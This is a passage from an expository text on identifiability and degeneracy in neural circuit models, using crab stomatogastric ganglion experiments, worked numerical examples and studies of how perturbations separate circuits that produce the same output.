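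In the STG experiments, the researchers had cut the ganglion off from the rest of the nervous system. A map of the whole nervous system would include MCN5, which is itself a neuron, and a model built from that map might switch LPG between rhythms without anyone adding a peptide from outside. Neuromodulation therefore does not make emulation impossible in principle. But the modeller would need to know that MCN5 releases both glutamate and Gly¹-SIFamide, which cells have receptors for them, and what those receptors do to each cell's channels. Recordings could supply some of this information. Many peptides also diffuse to cells that have no synapse with the releasing neuron, so a map of synapses misses some of the routes by which neurons affect one another.

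How much the wiring alone can predict also depends on the output being predicted. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave all the neurons in their fruit fly model the same simple electrical properties, and the model still identified many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. That may be because their main question was which neurons a sensory signal reaches, which depends heavily on the connections. The timing of a burst depends much more on the cells' ion channels. A model with the right connections and uniform cells could therefore predict quite well which neurons respond to sugar and still be unable to predict when LPG will burst.

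## Why outputs may fail to identify a mechanism

Researchers cannot infer most of a crab's conductances from its pyloric rhythm, or the rhythm from the wiring diagram. To resolve such an ambiguity, they could record for longer, use a better electrode or run a different kind of experiment. Which of these will help depends on why the original measurement was not enough.

If two people stand on a bathroom scale together and it reads 150 kilograms, nobody can work out either person's weight from the reading, however accurate the scale is. If one person stands on a scale whose reading wobbles by a few kilograms, repeated readings will give the weight. A model parameter is structurally non-identifiable from a given kind of data if, as in the first case, more than one value would fit even perfect, unlimited data of that kind. It is practically non-identifiable if, as with a single reading in the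 second case, perfect data would settle its value but the available data are too few or too noisy, which more data of the same kind can fix.

### How the solution set depends on the tests

The solution set, the settings whose output lies within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target, depends on which tests the experimenter runs. Let $U$ be the set of inputs that the experimenter tries, such as injected currents, temperatures or drugs. Let $O(\theta,u)$ be the model's output for input $u$ and $O^*(u)$ the real circuit's output, where "output" covers only what the experimenter records. Then

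$$S(U,\varepsilon) = \{\theta : d(O(\theta,u),\,O^*(u)) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } u \in U\}$$

If the experimenter adds an input $v$, a setting has to pass all the old tests and the new one:

$$S(U \cup \{v\},\varepsilon) = S(U,\varepsilon) \cap S(\{v\},\varepsilon) \subseteq S(U,\varepsilon)$$

Adding an input can only shrink the set of matching settings or leave it unchanged. If the set becomes empty, the model cannot match the circuit within the tolerance, and something in the model is probably wrong. Requiring the model to match an additional output has the same effect as adding an input.

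The rule depends on judging each test separately. If a modeller limits the average error instead, a low error on an easy test can offset a high error on another, so a bad setting passes. For example, a setting with errors of 0.08 and 0.01 on two tests would fail the first under a limit of 0.05, but its average error is 0.045, which is within the limit.

A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if it still takes several values in the solution set when $U$ contains every permitted input and $\varepsilon$ is zero. Changing which inputs are permitted or which outputs are recorded can therefore make the parameter identifiable.

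### Three channels, one response

Consider a cell with three types of channel whose gates never move, so that the conductances are constant. Their reversal potentials are −80, −40 and 0 mV. With conductances of 6.25, 0 and 3.75 nS and an injected current $I$, the voltage obeys

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - 6.25\,(V+80) - 3.75\,V = I - 10\,(V+50)$$

The settings (3.75, 5, 1.25) and (2.5, 7.5, 0) give the same equation. Each of the three cells has a total conductance of 10 nS and rests at −50 mV. If they also have the same capacitance, they respond identically to any injected current.

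Because $(V+80) + V = 2(V+40)$ at every voltage, removing 1 nS from each of the outer two channels and adding 2 nS to the middle one leaves the total current unchanged. The middle conductance can take any value from 0 to 7.5 nS, as long as the other two change to match. The voltage response determines only two numbers, the total conductance and the resting voltage, but the cell has three unknown conductances.

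A drug that blocks the third channel makes the cells behave differently.

| Conductances (nS) | Rest, no drug (mV) | Rest, third channel fully blocked (mV) | Rest, a tenth of the third channel blocked (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25, 0, 3.75 | −50 | −80 | −51.9 |
| 3.75, 5, 1.25 | −50 | −57.1 | −50.6 |
| 2.5, 7.5, 0 | −50 | −50 | −50.0 |

With a complete block, the total conductance and the resting voltages before and after the drug determine all three conductances. With a weak block, perfect data would still determine them, but the last two cells now differ by only 0.6 mV. If each measurement has a random error of 1 mV, a single reading is not enough to distinguish the two cells reliably. Averaging a hundred readings would reduce the error to 0.1 mV, which is small enough to distinguish them, unless the electrode also has an offset that changes when the drug is added, because averaging does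 not remove it.

Real channels have gates that open and close, which usually breaks such an exact trade-off. If we know how the gates behave and have a perfect recording of the voltage, we can calculate the state of every gate from its history. In the STG equations, the maximal conductances are then the only unknowns. Each instant of the recording gives one equation, so there are far more equations than unknowns. They have a single solution unless the currents are related as they are in the cell above.

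The millions of working pyloric circuits do not contradict this, because they had to match only in features such as the period and the phases, and their full voltage traces differ. Much of the non-identifiability in that model therefore comes from summarising the output. Even so, a complete trace would determine a real neuron's conductances only if the model's gates and shape were also right.

Armstrong (2019), in *Data assimilation for estimating electrophysiology simultaneously with connectivity*, tried to recover 24 parameters of a simulated circuit of three mutually inhibiting neurons: 12 ion-channel conductances, six synaptic conductances and six synaptic reversal potentials. The method searches for the parameters and the course of activity that best fit both the recorded voltages and the model's equations. Searches from 40 different starting guesses all reached the same solution when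 the method used all three voltages and a chaotic injected current with occasional steps. When the simulated neurons burst in sequence, the estimated synaptic conductances were all within 2 per cent of their true values.

The result depended heavily on the input and the recording. The searches did not converge when the injected current was a simple step or sine wave. When Armstrong supplied only the calcium concentrations, no two of the 40 searches agreed. When she also treated the time constants of the gates as unknown, many different sets of estimates fitted about equally well. These failures don't prove that the parameters are structurally non-identifiable, because a search can also fail by getting stuck or running out of time. In the calcium test, 36 of the 40 searches had not finished after 72 hours.

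### Different insides, identical behaviour

Some mechanisms cannot be told apart by their outputs, whatever the input. For example, a box might have a button that switches a lamp on or off with each press. The box could contain a machine with two states, "on" and "off", or one with four states in a ring, which moves one step per press and lights the lamp in every second state. Nobody could tell which machine is inside by pressing the button and watching the lamp.

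In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from it. For example, if a button on a box controls a lamp, and the lamp has responded normally to a thousand presses, the box might still contain a machine that leaves the lamp off for good after the thousandth press.

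Testing can confirm how a machine behaves if the number of its states has a known limit. If two machines with $n$ and $m$ states behave differently from their starting states, some sequence of at most $n+m-1$ inputs will reveal the difference. Someone who knew that the box had no more than 1,000 states could therefore confirm its behaviour with 1,001 presses. But with two buttons, the number of possible sequences doubles with every press, and a machine that misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 20 presses could take about a million attempts to catch. Moore's theorem does not apply directly to neurons, which are noisy and have continuous voltages. It does show that testing cannot establish how a black box behaves in general without some assumption about what could be inside.

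Continuous systems can have identical behaviour too. In a linear system, the rates of change are weighted sums of the variables $x$ and the input $u$, and the output $y$ is a weighted sum of the variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the variables affect one another. For any invertible matrix $T$, we can define new variables $z = Tx$, which obey

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = TAT^{-1}z + TBu, \qquad y = CT^{-1}z$$

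If the two systems start from corresponding states, they give the same output for every input. But $TAT^{-1}$ can describe quite different connections from $A$. Take two units that are not connected to each other, both receive the input, and add up to give the output:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -3x_2 + u, \qquad y = x_1 + x_2$$

Setting $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ gives

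$$\dot z_1 = -2z_1 + z_2 + 2u, \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1 - 2z_2, \qquad y = z_1$$

As a circuit, this system would have two units that excite each other, with the input and output both attached to the first. No test of input and output could distinguish it from the unconnected pair, but recording both units would. A sudden input makes both units of the unconnected pair respond at once, whereas in this circuit $z_2$ responds only after $z_1$ does.

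Non-linear systems usually have much less of this freedom. Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993) that if two networks from a broad class with non-linear units behave identically on all inputs, they have the same number of units and the same connection weights. The only exceptions are relabelled units, reversed signs and certain unusual weight settings. The theorem assumes that every unit has the same known response function and that the match is exact. A crab's neurons meet neither condition, but the theorem shows that matching behaviour can in principle identify a mechanism if one already knows enough about its parts.

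### Stiff and sloppy directions

Between a parameter that the data determine precisely and one that they leave completely open, there are many intermediate cases. Near the best fit, the increase in a model's error is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k a_k^2$$

where $a_k$ is the distance moved in direction $k$ of parameter space and $\lambda_k$ measures how stiff that direction is. If we tolerate an error of $\Delta$, we can move a distance of $\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda_k}$ along that direction. A direction that is a million times less stiff than another therefore lets the parameters move a thousand times as far.

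In the cell with three constant conductances, the direction that balances the middle channel against the outer two has zero stiffness without the drug. The weak block makes it slightly stiff, and at the middle setting in the table, a complete block makes it more than a hundred times stiffer than the weak block does. A structural problem corresponds to zero stiffness, and a practical problem often corresponds to stiffness that is small compared with the noise.

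Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues measured these directions in 17 published models of biological systems in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007). In every model, the values of $\lambda_k$ were spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten. No clear gap separated the directions that mattered from those that did not, so one could not simply delete the unimportant ones. They also argued that a model can make accurate predictions even if the data barely constrain most of its individual parameters. In Armstrong's circuit, a mild example, one calcium conductance came out 29 per cent too high, but the fitted model still burst in the right order, only slightly too fast.

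This is convenient for a modeller who wants predictions, but it makes the predictions weak evidence about the parameters. How weak the evidence is also depends on the experiments. In 2010, Joshua Apgar and colleagues calculated that a small set of well-chosen experiments could determine all the parameters of a standard sloppy model of a biochemical network that responds to growth factors. Their calculation assumed that the equations were correct, which a real experiment could not guarantee.

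### Wrong wiring from good data

Even when an analysis gives a single precise answer, that answer can be wrong because the model behind the analysis does not match the system. This often happens when researchers infer connections between neurons from their activity.

Suppose that neuron A drives neurons B and C, which are not connected to each other. A's activity, $a$, is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. B and C each respond with $a^2$ plus their own random noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher records all three but assumes that responses are straight lines, and fits

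$$c = \alpha a + \beta b + \text{constant}$$

With unlimited data, the best fit has $\beta \approx 0.96$ and $\alpha \approx 0.09$. The researcher would conclude that B drives C strongly and that A barely affects it, when in fact A drives C and B has no effect on it. A straight line in $a$ cannot reproduce the curve in C's response, but B's activity contains the same curve, so B substitutes for the missing term in the fit. If the researcher had included an $a^2$ term, it would have accounted for the correlation between B and C, and the fit would have shown no connection between them.

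In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) found this kind of error in simulated circuits whose neurons strongly affect one another. Even sophisticated algorithms with large amounts of data from every neuron tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected. Das and Fiete attribute the error to a mismatch between the true dynamics and the model the algorithm assumes. Such a mismatch is inevitable in the real world, according to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020).

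Das and Fiete suggest injecting strong noise or pushing the network far from its usual activity. In the example of A, B and C, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to B alone would reduce $\beta$ to about 0.05 and raise $\alpha$ to about 1.9. B would then vary mostly for reasons that do not affect C, and would be a poor stand-in for the curve. In a passage that Medical Xpress (2020) quotes, they suggest that with enough such data, even simple correlations could recover the connections much better than sophisticated algorithms can from undisturbed activity.

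Inferring connections from activity can also fail when the activity is too uniform. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a simulated network in which a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest. The neurons often fired together, so the recording covered too few patterns of activity, and the inferred connections were wrong even for the weakly coupled part of the network.

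Simulations show, however, that activity can contain enough information to recover the wiring. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* describes a method that misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of the connections in a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons under ideal conditions. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026), the reconstructed strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.99 for inhibitory synapses and 0.86 for excitatory ones. These simulations are weaker evidence about recordings from a brain, where nobody knows the correct model of the neurons and many of the cells go unrecorded.

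Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, worked out how unrecorded neurons affect measured connections. The measured effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is approximately the true connection plus a contribution from every path from neuron 1 to neuron 2 through hidden neurons. Each path's contribution is the product of its connection strengths and the gain of each hidden neuron along it, which is how much that neuron's firing changes with its input. A hidden neuron that inhibits itself after firing contributes less.

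Suppose that neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a strength of 1. It also excites a hidden neuron 3 with a strength of 2, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with a strength of −1. Neuron 3 has a gain of 0.5 and an effect of −2 on itself. The total effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is

$$1 + \frac{(-1)(0.5)(2)}{1 - (0.5)(-2)} = 0.5$$

Now remove neuron 3's effect on itself and add a hidden neuron 4, also with a gain of 0.5. Neuron 1 excites it with a strength of 2, and it inhibits neuron 3 with a strength of −1. The total becomes

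$$1 + (-1)(0.5)(2) + (-1)(0.5)(-1)(0.5)(2) = 0.5$$

The measured strength is the same in both circuits. Brinkman and colleagues built a similar pair of circuits whose measured effects also had nearly the same time course. They point out that enough data might reveal the small remaining differences, but the amount required could be impractically large.

In large simulated networks, the error depended on how synaptic strength scales with network size. If each synapse weakens in proportion to the number of inputs, the hidden neurons have almost no effect on the error. If it weakens only with the square root of that number, as some experiments on cultured tissue suggest, the typical error can reach half the size of the true connections. The main term of the error is then proportional to $\sqrt{1-f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of neurons recorded. Compared with recording almost no neurons, recording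 half reduces this term by only 29 per cent, and recording 90 per cent reduces it by 68 per cent. The problem is smaller in the STG than in the cortex, because a researcher can hope to record nearly every cell in the STG.

A recording of every neuron can still mislead if the analysis averages over them. Van Meegen, Kühn and Helias (2021), in *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, inferred how strongly two simulated populations were connected from their power spectra, which show how much the activity fluctuates at each frequency. In their model, the spectrum of the input to population 1 is

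$$S_{\text{input},1}(f) = 2D_1 + g_{11}^2\,S_1(f) + g_{12}^2\,S_2(f)$$

where $f$ is now frequency, $D_1$ is the strength of external noise, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the output spectra of the populations. The numbers $g_{11}$ and $g_{12}$ give the strength of the connections that population 1 receives from itself and from population 2. If the two output spectra are equal, only the sum $g_{11}^2 + g_{12}^2$ affects the result, and no amount of data of this kind can separate its two parts.

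Van Meegen and colleagues simulated one pair of populations with connections only within each population, and another pair with connections only between the two. The sum was 3 in every case, and the output spectra matched almost perfectly. For the pair connected to each other, the method wrongly inferred almost no connection between them. It gave the right answer for the unconnected pair only because chance fluctuations made the two spectra differ slightly. When the populations had different time constants, and so different spectra, the method recovered the connections well. Silencing one population would also distinguish the two cases in this model, because its partner would fall silent if it received all its input from the silenced population, but stay active if the two were unconnected.

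A similar ambiguity arises in models fitted to real recordings. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fits a model of the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement, to recorded activity. Networks with no internal connections fitted the recordings essentially as well as networks with strong connections that depended on the neurons' preferred directions of movement. Because the external input was also unknown, adjusting it during fitting could make up for whatever the internal connections did not supply.

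### Degeneracy, identifiability and underdetermination

Degeneracy is a property of a system, whereas identifiability depends on both the model and the kind of data. If two crabs produce the same rhythm with different channels, measuring all their channels makes the conductances identifiable, but the crabs remain degenerate with respect to that rhythm.

A parameter can also be non-identifiable without degeneracy. The recording may be too short, or the parameter may correspond to nothing in the animal. If a modeller writes the strength of a synapse as the product of two numbers, and only the product has a physical meaning, no experiment can determine the two numbers separately. This doesn't show that animals can build the synapse in different ways.

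Philosophers of science call the more general version of this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which theory to believe. They often disagree about whether serious rival theories exist. For the pyloric circuit, Prinz and colleagues could list the rivals, which share the same equations and differ only in their parameters. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that whether two theories fit all the same observations can change as new instruments and background knowledge become available. Structural non-identifiability can change in a similar way, because it holds only for a given model and kind of data. In the cell with three channels, a single drug removed it.

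The errors in inferred wiring are closer to Pierre Duhem's 1906 point that a test never applies to one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also relies on other assumptions. In the example of A, B and C, the data are incompatible with the combined hypothesis that B has no effect on C and that all responses are linear. The researcher kept the false assumption of linearity and wrongly concluded that B affects C.

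## Disturbances that separate circuits with the same output

A drug that blocked one type of channel distinguished three model cells that had responded identically to every injected current. Fyon and colleagues write that neurons with different parameters but equivalent behaviour respond to identical disturbances in "highly variable and unpredictable" ways. Experiments on crabs only partly support this. Pyloric circuits from different animals respond in much the same way over a wide range of temperature and acidity, and they diverge mainly when conditions become extreme.

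### Heat, acid and potassium

Crabs don't regulate their body temperature, so their neurons warm and cool with the sea. In 2010, Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues varied the temperature of isolated crab ganglia between 7 and 23 °C. The pyloric rhythm was about four times as fast at the warm end as at the cold end, but the phases of the PD, LP and PY neurons hardly changed.

This may seem surprising if crabs differ several-fold in their conductances, since heat affects every channel. But a disturbance that affects everything equally cannot reveal such differences. Suppose that warming multiplies every conductance, including those of the synapses, and the speed of every gate and calcium process by the same factor $k$. Each cell then obeys

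$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -k\Big(\sum_i I_i + \sum_s I_s\Big), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\,\frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

If we rescale time as $s = kt$, the factor $k$ disappears from both equations. The circuit goes through the same voltages as before, but $k$ times as fast. Two circuits that matched at 11 °C would still match at 21 °C, however different their conductances were.

Heat can separate circuits only if it affects some processes more than others. Physiologists measure this with the $Q_{10}$, the factor by which a process speeds up or grows when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Tang and colleagues found values from 1.8 to 4 for the currents and other properties that help to time LP's burst. To see why the spread matters, suppose that LP's delay consists of two steps, which take 300 and 200 milliseconds in one crab and 100 and 400 in another. Both crabs have a delay of 500 milliseconds.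 If 10 °C of warming doubles the speed of both steps, both delays fall to 250. If it doubles the speed of the first step and quadruples that of the second, the delays become

$$\frac{300}{2} + \frac{200}{4} = 200 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{2} + \frac{400}{4} = 150$$

and the difference between the crabs becomes visible.

Temperature can also rule out models without revealing any difference between animals. The real rhythm speeds up steadily as the temperature rises. Tang and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 model neurons with different conductances, and many of the bursting ones did not speed up in this way, so a modeller could reject them. More than one candidate would still remain. Fournier and colleagues recount that the search method they used had already produced several pyloric models that work over a range of temperatures.

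In 2012, Tang and colleagues reported that the circuits began to lose their rhythm above 23 °C, which they called a crash, and that the rhythm returned when they cooled the ganglion. The phases also differed more from crab to crab than they had at moderate temperatures. Some of this variation depended on whether the team had kept the crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks beforehand. The three groups performed alike between 11 and 23 °C, but above 23 °C, crabs from cold water had less regular rhythms than crabs from warm water.

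Changing the acidity gives a similar result. In 2018, Jessica Haley, David Hampton and Marder exposed two crab ganglia, the STG and the one that drives the heart, to pH values from 5.5 to 10.4. The rhythms generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold change in hydrogen ion concentration. Sensitivity varied widely between animals and between the two ganglia, so a crab with a robust stomach circuit would not necessarily have a robust heart circuit.

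The usual measurements of period and phase are undefined once a rhythm breaks down, which makes it hard to compare failures. To address this, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, cut recordings of PD and LP from 426 crabs into 94,844 pieces of 20 seconds. They described the spike timing in each piece with a fixed list of numbers and used t-SNE to place similar pieces close together on a map. They labelled the regions of the map by hand, which gave 12 states ranging from regular bursting to silence. They left out PY because its spikes are hard to identify when the rhythm is irregular.

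The map showed that circuits fail in several ways, partly depending on the disturbance. In high pH, every circuit that left the regular state first entered one in which PD kept bursting but LP skipped cycles or fired only a single spike. Heat and extra potassium produced more varied failures. In low pH and high potassium, the bursts became steadily less regular before the rhythm failed, but in high pH and high temperature they did not. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms of failure differ. The pH results come from only six animals, so they are weak evidence of how crabs generally respond. But earlier work on isolated pacemaker neurons also found that a cell's robustness to pH was only moderately related to its robustness to heat. Testing a circuit with both should therefore reveal more than testing it with either alone.

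### Cutting off the neuromodulators

Neurons elsewhere in the nervous system supply the STG with neuromodulators through a single nerve. Cutting or blocking this nerve removes a large part of that supply at once. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues analysed recordings from 141 preparations before and after this operation. The table shows how the probability of a circuit being in each of the most affected states changed.

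| State | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Regular | −30.9 |
| PD bursts, LP is weak or skips cycles | +10.0 |
| Irregular bursting | +5.8 |
| PD bursts, LP is silent | +4.6 |
| LP is silent, PD does not burst regularly | +3.1 |
| Both silent | +2.5 |

Some preparations kept a regular rhythm, while others moved among several irregular states. The regular rhythms were rather alike. Their period had roughly doubled, the firing rates of PD and LP had roughly halved, and LP still started its burst at about the same phase. A researcher who studied only the regular recordings would have seen a fairly uniform response to the operation and missed most of the differences between animals.

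Hidden differences in conductances probably contribute to the varied failures. But the nerve releases an unknown mixture of modulators, which can differ from crab to crab, so cutting it is not the same disturbance in every animal. Two identical circuits could respond differently because one had been receiving more of a particular peptide. Damage is another possible cause. About 20 per cent of the baseline recordings in the full data set fell outside the regular state, and regular rhythms were less common when researchers had inserted electrodes into the cells.

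Applying a known dose of a modulator after cutting the nerve makes the comparison between animals fairer. Sara Haddad and Marder did this in 2018 while warming the ganglion. Removing the modulatory input made the rhythm less robust to heat. The peptide proctolin and the drug oxotremorine, which mimics some effects of acetylcholine, made it more robust, while serotonin made it less robust. Circuits from different animals still crashed at considerably different temperatures. These experiments are better evidence of differences within the circuits, although the circuits might differ in recent history or condition as well as in their conductances.

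### Escape and release

Heat and modulators affect so many processes that it is hard to say why two crabs respond differently. The reasons are easier to trace in a circuit of two neurons. Two neurons that inhibit each other can take turns firing, and many rhythmic circuits contain such a pair. If each synapse works only while the sending cell's voltage is above a threshold, a turn can end in two ways.

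In release, the active cell controls the switch. Its voltage gradually falls, and when it drops below the threshold, the cell stops inhibiting its partner, which rebounds and begins to fire. In escape, the inhibited cell controls the switch. It recovers while its partner is still active, often with the help of the hyperpolarization-activated current, and when its voltage rises above the threshold, it inhibits and silences the active cell.

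These mechanisms can produce exactly the same voltages. Ignoring individual spikes, suppose that the active cell starts each turn at −30 mV and falls by 10 mV per second, while the inhibited cell starts at −60 mV and rises by 10 mV per second. When a turn ends, the cells swap places and start again from −30 and −60. If the threshold is −40 mV, the active cell reaches it after one second and the turn ends by release. If the threshold is −50 mV, the inhibited cell reaches it after one second and the turn ends by escape. In both circuits, the active cell goes from −30 to −40 and the inhibited cell from −60 to −50 on every turn. No recording of the undisturbed voltages, however long or precise, could distinguish the two circuits.

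| Disturbance | Length of a turn, release (s) | Length of a turn, escape (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inhibited cell recovers 25% faster | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Active cell tires 25% faster | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Both change 25% faster | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Threshold rises by 2 mV | 0.8 | 1.2 |

As the table illustrates, a disturbance can separate two mechanisms only if it acts on what differs between them. The circuits differ in which cell ends the turn, so changing the timing of either cell alone distinguishes them. Speeding up both cells equally does not, for the same reason that uniform warming would not distinguish two crabs. Raising the threshold separates the circuits best, because it shortens the turns in one and lengthens them in the other.

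Ekaterina Morozova, Peter Newstein and Marder tested this kind of circuit in 2022. They isolated pairs of crab STG neurons with drugs and used a dynamic clamp to add artificial inhibitory synapses and hyperpolarization-activated currents, which produced both escape and release circuits. The escape circuits tolerated warming, but they burst only when the synapse and the added current were closely matched in strength. This makes sense because a stronger synapse requires more current to lift the inhibited cell against it. The release circuits tolerated a mismatch but often failed when warmed. A modulatory current restored the rhythm in release circuits and had little effect in escape circuits.

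A researcher studying a pair of neurons whose mechanism is unknown could therefore warm them and, if the rhythm stopped, add the modulator. Recovery would suggest that the pair uses release but would not prove it, because escape and release are the ends of a continuum and many circuits use a mixture of the two.

### Matched circuits, unmatched responses

Marder's laboratory had used similar hybrid circuits to test whether a modulator has a reliable effect when circuits differ. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009), in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, connected pairs of crab gastric mill neurons through artificial inhibitory synapses, added an artificial hyperpolarization-activated current, and varied the strengths of both. They mapped which combinations made the neurons burst in alternation, first in ordinary saline and then with serotonin or oxotremorine.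 Each drug enlarged the range of combinations that produced alternating bursts and, on average, made the bursts more frequent. But bursting slowed in a few circuits, so the average response, though reliable, would have been a poor guide to how those circuits responded.

Both drugs act on the neurons themselves, but the effect on the rhythm also depends on the rest of the circuit. Gutierrez and Marder (2014), in *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*, studied this with the five-neuron model in which a hub neuron connects a fast pair of neurons to a slow pair. They found 143 versions of the hub that oscillated at about 0.57 cycles per second in isolation but had widely different conductances, and put each version into the same network. With one set of synaptic strengths, the network behaved almost identically whichever hub it contained, but with another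 set its behaviour depended on the hub's conductances.

They also describe two neurons that oscillated at nearly the same rate, although one had 45 nS of calcium conductance and the other had 10 nS. When the first was the hub, one of the slow neurons fell silent and the other four oscillated at a moderate rate. When the second was the hub, all five oscillated, and the hub oscillated with the slow pair.

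A researcher could have told these two neurons apart before putting them in a network, because their burst lengths and amplitudes were quite different and a brief pulse of current shifted their timing differently. The 143 hubs also matched only in frequency, so they are a clear case of equivalence on one measurement but a weaker example of cells whose full behaviour is the same. But the network in which every hub worked equally well shows that the rule about disturbances gives only a necessary condition. Changing a hub's conductances acts directly on what differs between the versions, yet it makes almost no difference to that network's output.

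Paclet and Duprat describe a 2021 experiment in which Powell and colleagues compared two versions of the crab's gastric mill circuit. A sensory input affected both in similar ways, so its effect would not have shown which version was active.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, compared many disturbances in a large population of models. They joined pairs of simulated neurons with mutual inhibition and kept 7,690 circuits in which the cells alternated almost exactly half a cycle apart, but whose periods could range from 100 to 800 milliseconds. They then changed one conductance in one cell, in 15 steps down to zero or up to twice its original value, and scored the circuit's stability from 0 to 1 by how well it kept its original phase over the whole range.

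Increasing the transient calcium conductance hardly affected most of the circuits, and removing the hyperpolarization-activated current disrupted most of them. Neither disturbance would separate the circuits very well, because most of them responded in the same way. Reducing the slow calcium conductance was more informative, since the stability scores were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. If a disturbance stops the rhythm in half of the candidate circuits, testing it on the real circuit eliminates half of them. If it stops the rhythm in only 5 per cent, the real circuit will usually keep its rhythm, and 95 per cent of the candidates will remain.

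A second disturbance is useful only if it gives information the first did not. Onasch and Gjorgjieva found that most pairs of stability scores were uncorrelated, so a circuit's response to one change was usually little help in predicting its response to another. In one of the exceptions, circuits that tolerated an increase in the transient potassium current also tended to tolerate a decrease in the slow calcium current, probably because the two currents act on similar timescales in opposite directions. An experimenter who had already tested one of these changes would therefore learn less from testing the other.

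The responses were also hard to trace to a particular cell. When a change stopped a circuit, it usually silenced the cell whose conductances Onasch and Gjorgjieva had not altered. Even among circuits with the same disturbed cell, the outcome often depended on the other cell. A disturbed cell that received strong inhibition was especially likely to fail without its hyperpolarization-activated current, as expected if the circuit relied on escape. So if a mutation silenced one neuron in an animal, the faulty channel might be in a different neuron.

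Fournier and colleagues saw similar differences among their 100 matched pyloric models. In one model, nearly all the changes they tried to a pair of synapses left the rhythm intact, while another lost it much more easily. A model's position within its solution set helps explain this. One model had LP conductances close to the edge of the working region, so a small change to LP could stop the rhythm when the same change to PD or PY would not. However, all 100 models tolerated synaptic changes better than changes inside their cells, so this property cannot help to choose among them.

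Randomly changing many conductances shows how fragile a model is but not which current makes it fragile. Blocking a single current could be more informative. In one of the models, the calcium-dependent potassium current contributed almost nothing to PY's activity, while in another its contribution was clearly visible. A drug that blocked this current in PY should barely affect the first model but could alter the second.

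### Predicting the effect of light

In optogenetics, researchers give chosen types of neuron light-sensitive channels, then switch those neurons on or off with light. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues used this technique in the mouse cortex to test whether models fitted to undisturbed activity had captured the mechanism that produces it.

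They begin with two areas, A and B, that are always either both active or both quiet. In a feedforward circuit, an input activates A, and A then activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area has its own input and can activate the other. Suppose that the input to A arrives on 75 per cent of trials in the feedforward circuit, and that in the recurrent circuit each area's input arrives independently on 50 per cent of trials. Both areas are then active on

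$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.75$$

of trials in the recurrent circuit too. An observer who could see only whether each area was active would never be able to distinguish the circuits. If the observer silences B, A is still active on 75 per cent of trials in the feedforward circuit but on only 50 per cent in the recurrent one. Forcing A to be active would be useless, because B would follow in both. That disturbance tests the connection from A to B, which the circuits share.

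Sourmpis and colleagues built a 500-neuron spiking version of each circuit and made their activity nearly identical. They then fitted models to recordings from each. Standard models had smooth units and could form any connection. Biologically constrained models had spiking neurons and a bias towards sparse connections between areas. They also followed Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, and their inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area. The team then switched area B on or off in the circuits and the models, without refitting the models. The table gives the mismatch between each model's activity and the circuit's, with the feedforward circuit first in each cell and the recurrent circuit second.

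| Model | Undisturbed | With light |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.28 |
| Without spikes | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.46 |
| Without the sparsity preference | 0.20, 0.19 | 1.37, 0.19 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.54, 1.19 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.86, 2.21 |
| Standard | 0.16, 0.17 | 1.15, 1.22 |

All the models matched the undisturbed activity about equally well, and the standard ones had a slight advantage. With light, the standard models' predictions of how often A would respond were wrong by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained models. Many figures in the right-hand column are uncertain, including the 1.37 for the model without the sparsity preference, but the overall difference between the standard and fully constrained models is clear.

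Dale's law and local inhibition explained most of the improvement. The light acts on particular cell types, and these two constraints restrict how each type can affect other neurons. A model without them can reproduce the recordings even if it includes an inhibitory neuron with an excitatory connection or a connection to the wrong area. Such an error has little effect until light drives that neuron strongly.

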